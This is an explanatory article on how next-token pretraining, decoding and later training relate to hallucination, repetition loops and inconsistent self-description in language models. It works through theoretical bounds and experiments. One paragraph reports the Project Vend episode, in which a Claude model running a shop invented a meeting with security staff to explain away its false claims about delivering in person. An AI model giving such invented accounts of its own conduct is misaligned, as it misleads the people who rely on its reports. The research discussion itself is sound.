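# How next-token pretraining shapes hallucination, repetition and persona consistency in language models

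## Next-token training and the three failures

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all run on such networks. Companies first train the network to predict an enormous quantity of existing text, then train it to behave as an assistant. The resulting assistants sometimes state invented facts with confidence, get stuck repeating a phrase, or give wrong accounts of what they are. Training on prediction is a plausible cause of these failures because it comes first and supplies most of what the network learns, but how strong that explanation is depends on details of the training.

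### What the loss measures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers. Most English tokens are whole words, so the examples here use words.

The model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before it. With q for the model's probability and the upright bar for "given":

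q(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any distribution over whole texts. That is why Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attach little importance to the word-by-word format. Human speakers also produce one word at a time. On the paper's account, the statistically important fact is that training fits the model to a distribution of text.

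In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and then gives "the" 0.77. Their example stops there, but if the model then gave "fish" 0.50, the probability of "all the fish" after those opening words would be 0.44 × 0.77 × 0.50, or about 0.17.

The cross-entropy loss for each word is the negative logarithm of its probability. It is 0.82 for "all", 0.26 for "the" and 0.69 for "fish", an average of 0.59 per word. A perfect prediction would have a loss of zero. If the model had given "fish" a probability of one in a thousand, the loss for that word would have been 6.9. Training adjusts the network's parameters, billions of numbers in a large model, to reduce the average loss over the whole corpus. Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, minimizing the total loss maximizes the probability the model gives to the training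 text, which statisticians call maximum likelihood.

Now write p for the distribution that the training texts come from. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the loss as an average over p of −log q(x), where x is a whole text. Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside that average splits it in two:

loss = Σ p(x) log [1 / p(x)] + Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

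The first sum is the entropy of the data, and nothing about the model can change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution to the model, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and reaches zero only when q equals p. Minimising the loss therefore minimises this divergence. (In practice developers have a finite corpus, so they minimise an estimate of it.)

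The formula weights each text by p(x), its share of the data. A false statement that never occurs in the data has zero weight and adds nothing to the sum. A model that assigns probability to such a statement is penalized only indirectly, because less probability is left for real text.

Comparing two flawed models on data in which every statement is true shows how little fabrication can add to the loss. One model spreads 10% of its probability over falsehoods and is otherwise perfect, so each true statement gets nine-tenths of its proper share. Its divergence is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The other never produces a falsehood, but it gives a probability of only one in a billion to a group of true statements that makes up 1% of the data, and divides the rest correctly. Its divergence is about 0.151, so the model that fabricates a tenth of the time is better by the measure that training uses. If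 the second model had given the neglected group no probability at all, its loss would be infinite. Swapping p and q in the divergence would reverse the ranking, because any probability on a statement absent from the data would then carry an infinite penalty.

The loss is still lowest at q = p, and Kalai and colleagues note that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would generate no falsehoods. But every real model is imperfect, and the asymmetric loss penalizes some errors less than others. The loss also has no term for truth, so if the corpus repeats a myth, assigning that myth a high probability lowers the loss.

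### Calibration

The same loss pushes a model towards calibration, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out true. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. A forecaster can be calibrated without being well informed. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every morning is calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

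Suppose it rained on only half of the days when the forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain. The forecaster's average cross-entropy loss on those days is 0.78, and a forecast of 50% would have lowered it to 0.69. Kalai and colleagues generalize this argument to language models. If scaling a group of the model's probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not yet reached a minimum.

Calibration can refer to the probabilities inside the network or to the confidence that an assistant expresses in words. The two can differ. For example, a network may assign a low probability to each of hundreds of dates, while the assistant states one of them without expressing any doubt.

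### From predictor to assistant

During pretraining, the network always predicts the next token from human-written text. If it gives "the" the highest probability after "thanks for" but the document has "all", the training procedure records the loss and uses "all" as context for the next prediction. This method is called teacher forcing. When the finished model generates text, nobody corrects its tokens, and each one becomes part of the context for the next. Some researchers think this mismatch between training and generation, known as exposure bias, causes errors that lead to further errors.

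Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. It can already serve as a crude assistant if the document looks like a conversation with an AI assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

Developers now also change the network itself through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two steps. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses. The loss is again cross-entropy, so the model is still learning to predict the next token. In preference alignment, people usually mark one of two responses as better, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) or a similar method makes responses like the preferred one more likely.

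Marks and colleagues distinguish the network from the character whose lines it writes. To predict a novel or a forum thread, a network has to model the people in it. A persona is the set of traits, beliefs and style that the network attributes to a speaker. "The Assistant" is the persona whose turns a chat model learns to write.

### Choosing the next token

A trained model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a decoding method uses them to choose tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each one, and retains the most probable few, to find a continuation that is probable as a whole. Sampling instead draws tokens at random according to these probabilities, so a token with probability 0.15 is chosen about 15% of the time.

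A weakness of plain sampling is that it can pick tokens from the "unreliable tail". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) uses this term for the tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold a noticeable share of the probability. If the chance of picking a tail token is 1% at each step, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of including at least one.

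Two adjustments deal with this. Temperature divides the network's raw scores by a number before converting them to probabilities; numbers below 1 sharpen the distribution, and numbers above 1 flatten it. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman's team introduced, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p, discards the rest and rescales. (This p is a setting and has nothing to do with the data distribution above.) Here is what each does to the words after "So long and thanks for", with Jurafsky and Martin's figures for temperature and the nucleus column worked out from them:

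| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.16 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

At temperature 0.1, sampling is nearly greedy. Every column uses the same network, so two people running the same model with different settings can see quite different behaviour.

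### The three failures

A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as if it were known. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines it only as plausible and false, but the presentation matters too, since a wrong guess does much less harm when the assistant labels it as a guess. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. The three different answers suggest that the network had no single date stored, yet it expressed no doubt in any of them.

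A repetition loop is output that repeats the same words or steps and fails to leave the pattern. Repetition alone is harmless, as in the chorus of a song. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, the continuation credited the study to researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then kept repeating the university's name until the passage ended. Plain sampling from the same model and opening produced no such loop, but it did produce gibberish about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros".

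The third failure is inconsistent self-description, where an assistant's account of itself is false or changes with the conversation. The mistake is often about who developed the model. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer; UI-TARS, which ByteDance built, named Alibaba Cloud. A leading question can be enough to confuse a model about its identity, as happened in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) when researchers asked an OpenAI model which version of Claude it was. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models disguised questions about their identity. Some almost never gave a false answer, while others did so in most conversations.

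Assistants also describe themselves as human. Marks and colleagues give a mild example, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our bodies" when explaining why people crave sugar. In an extreme case, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an earlier Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions included the words "You are a digital agent", but on 1 April it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that it could do neither. The model returned to normal after inventing a meeting at which security staff had supposedly explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not establish what caused the episode.

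### Where the failures enter

Hallucination, repetition and persona inconsistency all occur in models built by the same process. Developers collect text, fit a network to it by minimizing cross-entropy, train the network further, evaluate the result and choose a decoding rule. Researchers disagree about which of these five steps introduces each failure.

One possible explanation is that the training objective, cross-entropy loss, causes the fault even when the data is clean. For instance, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate of a calibrated pretrained model.

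The training data are another source of these failures. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) point to how unevenly the data cover different facts. For example, if a corpus states that brand A's shoes are red a thousand times as often as it states that brand B's are blue, a model may come to associate shoes with red and ignore the brand. The data also contain many human speakers, who have bodies, so a model may talk as if it has one too.

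Decoding is the candidate that the unicorn story brings to mind, since one network looped under one rule and rambled under another.

Failures can also come from what a particular architecture learns to compute, which may differ from what the loss rewards. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The correct answer is one, and finding it requires no rare fact, but the network receives tokens rather than individual letters.

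The last possible cause is the training and grading that come after pretraining. Most tests of language models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so developers who select for high scores favor models that guess when unsure.

The possible causes can be hard to tell apart, because the data define the objective, and together they produce the network. But they imply different remedies. Changing the settings on a finished model should fix a fault in decoding, and different tests and rewards should fix a fault in grading. A fault in the objective would remain even if developers removed every error from the corpus.

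## The view that next-token training makes some hallucination unavoidable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) began a line of argument that a base model would invent facts even if its training corpus contained no false statements. The paper's example is a sentence about a woman called Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. People often post sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well should expect them and give a fair probability to "sandwich" after "tuna". But the model can't work out from other people's posts what Wilkins ate on a given day, so when it generates such a sentence from scratch, the sentence is almost certain to be false.

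In 2025 and 2026, Kalai, Vempala and colleagues gave a more general proof. It compares generating text with sorting examples into two classes, a task that statisticians understand much better.

### Using a language model as a classifier

The argument starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For hallucination, E contains every plausible text with at least one falsehood in it. The argument assumes perfect training data, so the data distribution p gives E zero probability. The model's distribution q usually gives E some probability, and that probability is the model's error rate.

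In this test, someone sees a text and must decide whether it is valid. The text has a 50% chance of coming from the training distribution and a 50% chance of being an error picked uniformly at random from E. Random guessing gives the wrong answer half the time.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set, and to call it an error otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of the test that this rule gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any model,

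error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to erroneous ones, and it is tiny for many kinds of fact. For a person's birthday it is 1/364, because one date is correct and the other 364 are wrong.

The last term, δ, measures calibration in a weak sense. It is the difference between the probability that a text generated by the model is above the cut-off and the probability that a text drawn from the training data is. Anyone with access to the model and its data can estimate δ by generating a thousand texts, sampling a thousand training texts, and counting how many in each set are above the cut-off. If the counts are 620 and 600, δ is about 0.02.

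Pretraining should keep δ small for the same reason that it pushes a model towards calibration in general. If the probabilities of the texts in T are scaled slightly up or down, the loss changes with the scaling factor at a rate of size δ, so unless δ is zero, scaling in one of the two directions would lower the loss. A model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero, like the forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every morning.

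### Why the bound holds

The proof counts mistakes on each side of the cut-off.

Above the threshold of 1/|E|, the classifier's mistakes are the errors it accepts as valid. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the test draws from E half the time and picks evenly within it. But the model generates each of these errors with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test. So the model's probability of generating an error above the threshold is at least twice the probability of a misclassification there.

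Below the cut-off, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. Suppose 30% of real text falls here. That text makes up 15% of the test, because only half the test comes from real text. If δ is small, the model also places about 30% of its probability below the cut-off. Very little of that can go to valid texts, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the results from above and below the cut-off gives the bound.

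The bound can be very tight, as in the case of a single unknown birthday. Suppose the model had no training data on the date and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 days, without the option of declining to answer. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and misclassifies half the test. δ is zero because no text lies above the cut-off. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7253%, while the model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7260%.

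### Facts that appear once

To apply the bound to a whole corpus, one needs to know how many facts are missing from it. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this number from the corpus alone, and I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

The singleton rate, the share of the data made up of facts that appear exactly once, is a good estimate of the probability that the next fact is one the corpus lacks. Statisticians call that probability the missing mass. Suppose a corpus contains N statements about people's birthdays. A statement is new relative to the other N − 1 exactly when its subject appears once in the corpus. The expected share of statements about people who appear once therefore equals the chance that a statement is new relative to N − 1 others. Reading one more statement changes that chance by at most 1/N on average, so the singleton rate is also a good estimate of the chance that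 the next statement after all N concerns someone new.

Kalai and colleagues then consider arbitrary facts, meaning that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the answers to all other questions. The training data either give that answer or abstain. For a question that the data never answer, training provides no information about the answer, so the proof can treat the answer as if someone picked it after training had finished. By then the classifier's verdict on every candidate is fixed, and on average it will be wrong half the time. The misclassification rate is therefore at least about half the missing mass. The factor of two in the bound cancels the half, and with a probability of at least 99%,

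error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples.

If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthdays appear only once, the bound starts at 20%. The second term subtracts about half a percentage point. The third subtracts another 1.5 points with 100 million examples, which leaves about 18%, but nearly 12 points with a million. Subtracting δ gives the final bound. As a rule of thumb, a well-calibrated model trained on a very large corpus gets at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

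It would be easy to read this as a claim that the model gets those particular people wrong, the ones it has read about once. The proof requires no such thing. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm that memorises every answer in the data, including the ones that appear once. On unseen questions it abstains as often as the data do and otherwise guesses evenly. It is perfectly calibrated in their sense, and apart from a small sampling term its error rate is no higher than the singleton rate. All of its errors concern people it has never read about. The singletons only help to estimate how often such people will come up. (This algorithm also shows that nobody could prove a much higher bound from the same assumptions.)

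The 20% figure also applies to questions asked in the same proportions as they appear in the data. A user who asks only about film stars will see far fewer errors, and someone researching a family tree will see more.

In their 2023 paper, Kalai and Vempala had already derived a version of this result, using the word "monofact" for a fact that appears once in the training data. Their analysis did not cover prompts or let the model abstain. They guessed that half of all posts about what people ate might be monofacts, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of the meals it described. The newer theorem covers prompts and allows the corpus to contain many examples of people saying "I don't know". On this analysis, adding such examples isn't enough to prevent fabrication, because a base model learns to abstain about as often as people do in the data, and not specifically when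 it lacks the answer.

### Errors with other causes

The bound is close to zero for spelling because spelling follows patterns. A model sees the same words and regularities so often that it can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", and its misclassification rate is close to zero. The bound is also about zero for capital cities, because large corpora repeat them so often. No rule predicts that Australia's capital is Canberra, just as no rule predicts a person's birthday, but any large corpus repeats the fact thousands of times, so the singleton rate for capitals is about zero.

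The theorem does not account for invented references to books and articles, a kind of hallucination for which early chatbots were notorious. Authors publicize their work, so a typical title appears on a personal web page, a CV, a publisher's site and several indexes, and few titles should be singletons, which appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a pretrained model to fabricate references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible explanation, since the network has to store a vast number of other facts in the same parameters.

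The general bound covers errors that come from a poor model, because a poor model also misclassifies. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model has to finish "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The last two words are "out of" in both cases, so its answers can't depend on the pronoun. Over the two sentences it is wrong at least half the time, and more data would not help. Letter counting is a more recent example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right.

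These examples bear on what causes hallucination. The inequality links generated errors to misclassification, which can be high because the data lack the information or because the network can't represent the pattern. Only the first cause supports the claim that a model would still fabricate if both its corpus and its architecture were perfect.

Real corpora also contain falsehoods, which the theorem excludes by design. In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a set of questions that measures how far models reproduce human misconceptions, and called the resulting errors "imitative falsehoods". A model that repeats a popular myth has learned it from the data, unlike a model that invents a birthday it has no data on. The myth should therefore come out much the same each time, while invented dates should vary, as they did in DeepSeek-V3's three answers about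 Adam Kalai's birthday. Better data should reduce imitative falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that later training already makes models less prone to common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Models that escape the bound

Models that never hallucinate are easy to describe. One always outputs "I don't know". Another only recites passages from an error-free corpus. A third, which Kalai and colleagues propose, combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and declines everything else. All three are consistent with the theorem because their δ can be large.

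If a question in the training data is followed by a real answer 80% of the time and by "I don't know" the other 20%, the first of these models still puts all of its probability on "I don't know". Its δ is therefore 0.8, which is large enough to make the bound vacuous. But the model gives zero probability to every real answer in the corpus, so its cross-entropy loss is infinite. Pretraining would never produce this model, though a developer could easily build it.

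For this reason the 2025 preprint has a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." The theorem concerns calibrated predictors of text, and later training can move a model away from calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration plots for GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and after reinforcement learning they matched less well. These plots concern the choice between four letters, so they are only indirect evidence about calibration over the facts a model generates.

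A model with a large δ can also have good judgement. For example, an assistant that declines to answer more often than people on the internet do no longer matches the distribution of its training data, but it may be excellent at telling which questions it can answer correctly. Whether training can produce that ability is a separate question, as is the effect of scoring systems that reward guessing.

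Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration is enough on its own to prevent hallucination. Working within the 2023 framework, they define a model's innovation rate as the probability it assigns to statements absent from its training data. If that rate is above zero, the model almost certainly hallucinates. Suppose the world contains at most 1,000 facts of some kind, and a million candidate statements are absent from the corpus. If nothing distinguishes one unseen statement from another, each has at most a 0.1% chance of being true, so on average at least 99.9% of the probability that a model assigns to unseen statements falls on false ones. This holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and whether it spreads that probability over many statements or puts it all on one.

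The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones. That premise is reasonable for facts such as what someone ate for lunch, but it is false for arithmetic. A model that has learned how numbers work can safely say that 572 is less than 120,523, even if nobody had ever written that down. Das and Srivastava add that a model which receives feedback on whether its outputs are true might keep innovating while hallucinating less. Their result rules out a model that keeps making new claims about arbitrary facts, has no source of information about them, and avoids errors merely by being badly calibrated.

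Their own experiment is a weak test of this. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, then asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could be a review. The judges rejected a larger share of the texts when a larger share were new. But asking whether a text could be a review mostly tests fluency and has little to do with truth.

### Experiments with controlled repetition

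Miao and Kearns (2025) ran a more direct test in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, controlling how often each fact appeared. Kalai and Vempala refereed the published version.

The first set of experiments used film records from IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns copied each record a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, so that a few records had very many copies and most had few. They could vary the monofact rate from almost 0% to almost 100% by changing the shape of the distribution. They then sampled 10,000 records and used them to train a bigram model, which picks each item using only the one before it. The model generated 10,000 records, and a generated record counted as a hallucination if it was not among the true records.

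As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should have reached close to 100%, but the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the monofact rate in these models, so the shallower slope is consistent with it. Miao and Kearns did not try to check the inequality term by term. Hallucination increased with the monofact rate across their experiments, but the exact coefficients depended on the model and the data.

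Lowering the monofact rate in this design also gives the model fewer facts to learn. With 10,000 training records, a rate of 100% means 10,000 different facts, while a rate of zero means at most 5,000, because every fact appears at least twice. A bigram model therefore also has fewer different records to splice together wrongly. The results fit the theory, but rarity may not explain the whole effect.

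In the second set, Miao and Kearns created 10,000 synthetic biographies with seven attributes each, including name, birth date, home town and employer, and fine-tuned two sizes of Google's T5 and two of GPT-2 on them. Monofact rates ran from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, the models hallucinated less when the monofact rate was lower, and they also learned the facts faster.

They then deliberately made the models worse calibrated. In the smaller T5 model, with a monofact rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times during the last stage of training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions, such as completing "[Name]'s birthday is", stayed about the same. When training continued without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but hallucination remained high. This is good evidence that training on the next-token loss can improve a model's recall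 without making it stop fabricating.

The remedy looks less general. In both GPT-2 models, repeating examples early in training reduced hallucination by only 8–10%, and repeating them late increased it. Today's assistants resemble GPT-2 more than T5, in that each token depends only on the tokens before it. All four networks are also small by current standards and learned the biographies through fine-tuning, so these percentages aren't reliable forecasts for a large model's pretraining.

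Miao and Kearns think repetition works by concentrating probability on facts the model has learned well, so that free generation contains fewer guesses. They warn that the model may then keep producing the repeated facts. It may therefore make fewer errors partly because its output covers fewer topics.

### Avoiding errors by saying less

A separate branch of theory studies that trade-off without using probabilities. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an adversary and an algorithm. Both know a list of candidate languages, where a "language" is any infinite set of strings. The adversary secretly chooses one and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the algorithm must produce one that the adversary has not yet shown, and it is never told whether its output was correct.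 The algorithm wins if, after some finite number of steps, every string it produces belongs to the secret language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always win the generation game if the candidate languages can be written as a list, even an infinite one. An older version of the game, in which the algorithm has to name the secret language, usually can't be won. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no algorithm can do that for even fairly simple families of languages.

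A small example shows why generating is easier than naming the right candidate. Suppose one candidate contains all strings and the other contains only strings of even length. After the adversary has shown a thousand even-length strings, the algorithm still can't tell which candidate is right, but it can keep producing new even-length strings, which are correct in both cases.

The general algorithm, as *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes it, keeps a sequence of candidate languages that contain everything shown so far, each lying inside the one before. It produces strings from the furthest candidate it has reached. After enough steps, the secret language joins the sequence. Every later candidate lies inside it, so the output is valid from then on. In the early steps, the algorithm may draw on a candidate that fits the evidence but is wrong, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan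 compare to hallucination.

In the small case, if the secret language contains all strings, an algorithm that produces only even-length strings never makes a mistake, but it also never produces an odd-length one. The general algorithm can likewise narrow its output to increasingly sparse parts of the secret language. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse, a term for when a generative model produces only a fraction of the variety in its data.

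Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked how much of this loss is necessary. The answer depends on whether a generator must produce the full range of valid strings. Kalai and colleagues summarise work in this area, including *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), as showing that for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or miss part of that range.

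The result is more hopeful under a less demanding standard, which lists the strings of the secret language in a fixed order, such as by importance, and measures what fraction of the first n the algorithm ever produces as n grows. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, report their earlier proof that some algorithm achieves at least one half for every list of candidate languages. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it may not repeat the adversary's examples, and the adversary can present half of the strings before the algorithm produces them.

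But an average can hide large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei give the example of the whole numbers with a short run deleted starting at each power of two. The run is 11 numbers long at 1,024 and 21 numbers long at 1,048,576. The deleted share shrinks towards zero, yet the gaps grow without limit. When strings with similar meanings sit close together, a gap like this corresponds to a whole subject about which the generator produces almost nothing. The main result of their 2026 paper is that, for some lists of candidates, every algorithm that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large gaps.

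False examples make the game harder, as one would expect from imitative falsehoods. *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) cites a proof that if the adversary can keep adding false strings forever, success for every list of candidates is possible only when the false share of the examples shrinks to zero.

All of this seems to conflict with the statistical argument. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that an algorithm can eventually stop making errors, while Kalai and colleagues prove that calibrated models keep making them. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm, unlike a calibrated predictor, can ignore most of the language. Their theorem also requires that the candidate languages fit on a list, and arbitrary facts don't. If there are infinitely many people and each could have any of 365 birthdays, there are too many possible combinations for even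 an infinite list.

Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied collections of languages too large to list. They allowed the algorithm to keep making errors forever, but limited them to a given share of its outputs. For every share above zero, they found a collection for which an algorithm can stay within that error rate but no algorithm can do better. For some collections, an adversary can prevent the algorithm from ever producing a correct string. Birthdays are an example, because whenever the algorithm guesses a date for someone new, the adversary can decide that the person was born on another day.

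The algorithm can win the birthday game once statements of ignorance are added. If "I don't know when this person was born" is a valid string for every person the adversary has not yet mentioned, the algorithm can produce such strings forever without making an error or stating a birthday. Pretraining penalises this strategy, because a base model that gave almost no probability to birthdays would incur a large loss on every obituary in the corpus.

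## The view that the likelihood objective favours repetition and contradiction

A model that invents a birthday is still writing a kind of sentence that is common in its training data, but a model stuck in a repetition loop is writing something people almost never write. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a 16-layer network on about 100 million words of Wikipedia, gave it 50 words from an article and had it write the next 100 by greedy decoding. One continuation consisted of "We're going to crash" over and over. On average, 44% of the four-word sequences in the network's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text.

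Welleck and colleagues mainly blame the likelihood objective, though they accept that the architecture or the nature of human language may contribute. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives the actual next word. At a given probability, the loss is the same whether that word ranks first or third, yet greedy decoding and beam search rely on the highest-ranked words. Training also scores one word at a time, always after human-written text, so it never penalises the model for passages it would generate itself. To test their explanation, they changed the loss and checked whether the repetition went away.

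### Unlikelihood training

Their method adds a penalty for giving probability to words that the model should avoid. With q for the model's probability, the loss for the word xₜ is

−log q(xₜ | earlier text) − α Σ log [1 − q(c | earlier text)]

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The sum runs over every word c that has appeared in the text, except xₜ, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

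Suppose a text reads "languages including French, Spanish," and the next word is "German". The model gives "German" a probability of 0.2, "Spanish" 0.5 and "French" 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 goes to words that haven't appeared yet. With α = 1, the loss is 1.61 for "German", plus 0.69 for "Spanish" and 0.11 for "French", or 2.41 in total. If an update then moves 0.2 of the probability from "Spanish" to "Dutch", "German" still has 0.2, so the cross-entropy is 1.61 for both models. But the penalty for "Spanish" falls to 0.36, lowering the total to 2.07.

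This version still uses only human-written text. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation y₁ y₂ … by greedy decoding, and the loss is

−Σ log [1 − q(yₜ | prefix, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

where the sum covers only the words that belong to a repeated sequence. The penalty is largest where a loop is strongest. A repeated word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.99 adds 4.6. Welleck and colleagues used this loss for about half of 1,500 fine-tuning updates and an ordinary token-level loss for the rest.

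The results below include perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss per word. A perplexity of 26 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 26 words, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
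| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |

Sequence-level fine-tuning also worked on GPT-2, where it cut repeats from 50.6% to 4.2%.

Crowdworkers then chose the more natural of two continuations. They preferred the model trained with both penalties to the ordinary one 82% of the time when both used beam search. When the ordinary model used better decoding, they preferred the penalised model 59% of the time against nucleus sampling and 60% against beam search with a ban on repeated four-word sequences, but neither result was statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it 83% and 74% of the time in the same two comparisons.

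The third row of the table is the best evidence for the paper's thesis. That model predicts human text slightly better than the ordinary one and loops much less, so a low loss on the cross-entropy objective does not determine how much a model loops.

It is harder to show that the objective actively favours repetition. Welleck and colleagues found that even after human-written text, the ordinary model's top prediction was a word from the previous 128 words 62% of the time, while the actual next word was one of those words only 49% of the time. But this compares the most probable word with a typical one. If "the" has a probability of 0.3 and hundreds of rare words share the rest, a perfect model's top prediction is always "the", although people write it only 30% of the time. Even a perfect model could therefore show a gap in this direction, which is one reason other researchers blame decoding.

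The token-level penalty also moves the model's predictions away from the distribution in its data. Suppose that at some point in a text, people repeat a certain earlier word half the time and write a new word the other half. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the repeat a probability of one half. With the penalty at α = 1, the combined loss is lowest at one third. That may be a sensible correction for greedy decoding, but its success doesn't prove that the distribution that minimises cross-entropy is wrong.

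### Penalising contradictions

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the same kind of penalty to several faults in dialogue. They started with a small network trained to write Reddit comments from about 2.2 billion examples, and changed only which words they penalised.

When an ordinary language model wrote long answers to questions, 61.7% of the word sequences were repeats. Penalising words in repeated sequences reduced that share to 5.5%, compared with 1.0% in human answers.

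The penalty on each overused word depended on how far the model's use of it exceeded people's. The most common words made up 40% of the human dialogue in the data, but 49% of the model's dialogue without the penalty. A strong enough penalty lowered the model's share to 40% but raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4. A weaker penalty lowered the share to 43%, with a perplexity of 12.5.

Contradiction is more difficult because it can't be detected by counting words. Li and colleagues took their examples from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An existing dataset, Dialogue NLI, applies these labels to pairs of sentences from conversations in which people played assigned characters, each described by a few sentences such as "I do not like running." They used pairs that agreed or were neutral as positive examples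 and trained the model on them with cross-entropy. For contradictory pairs, they applied the penalty to every word of the second sentence.

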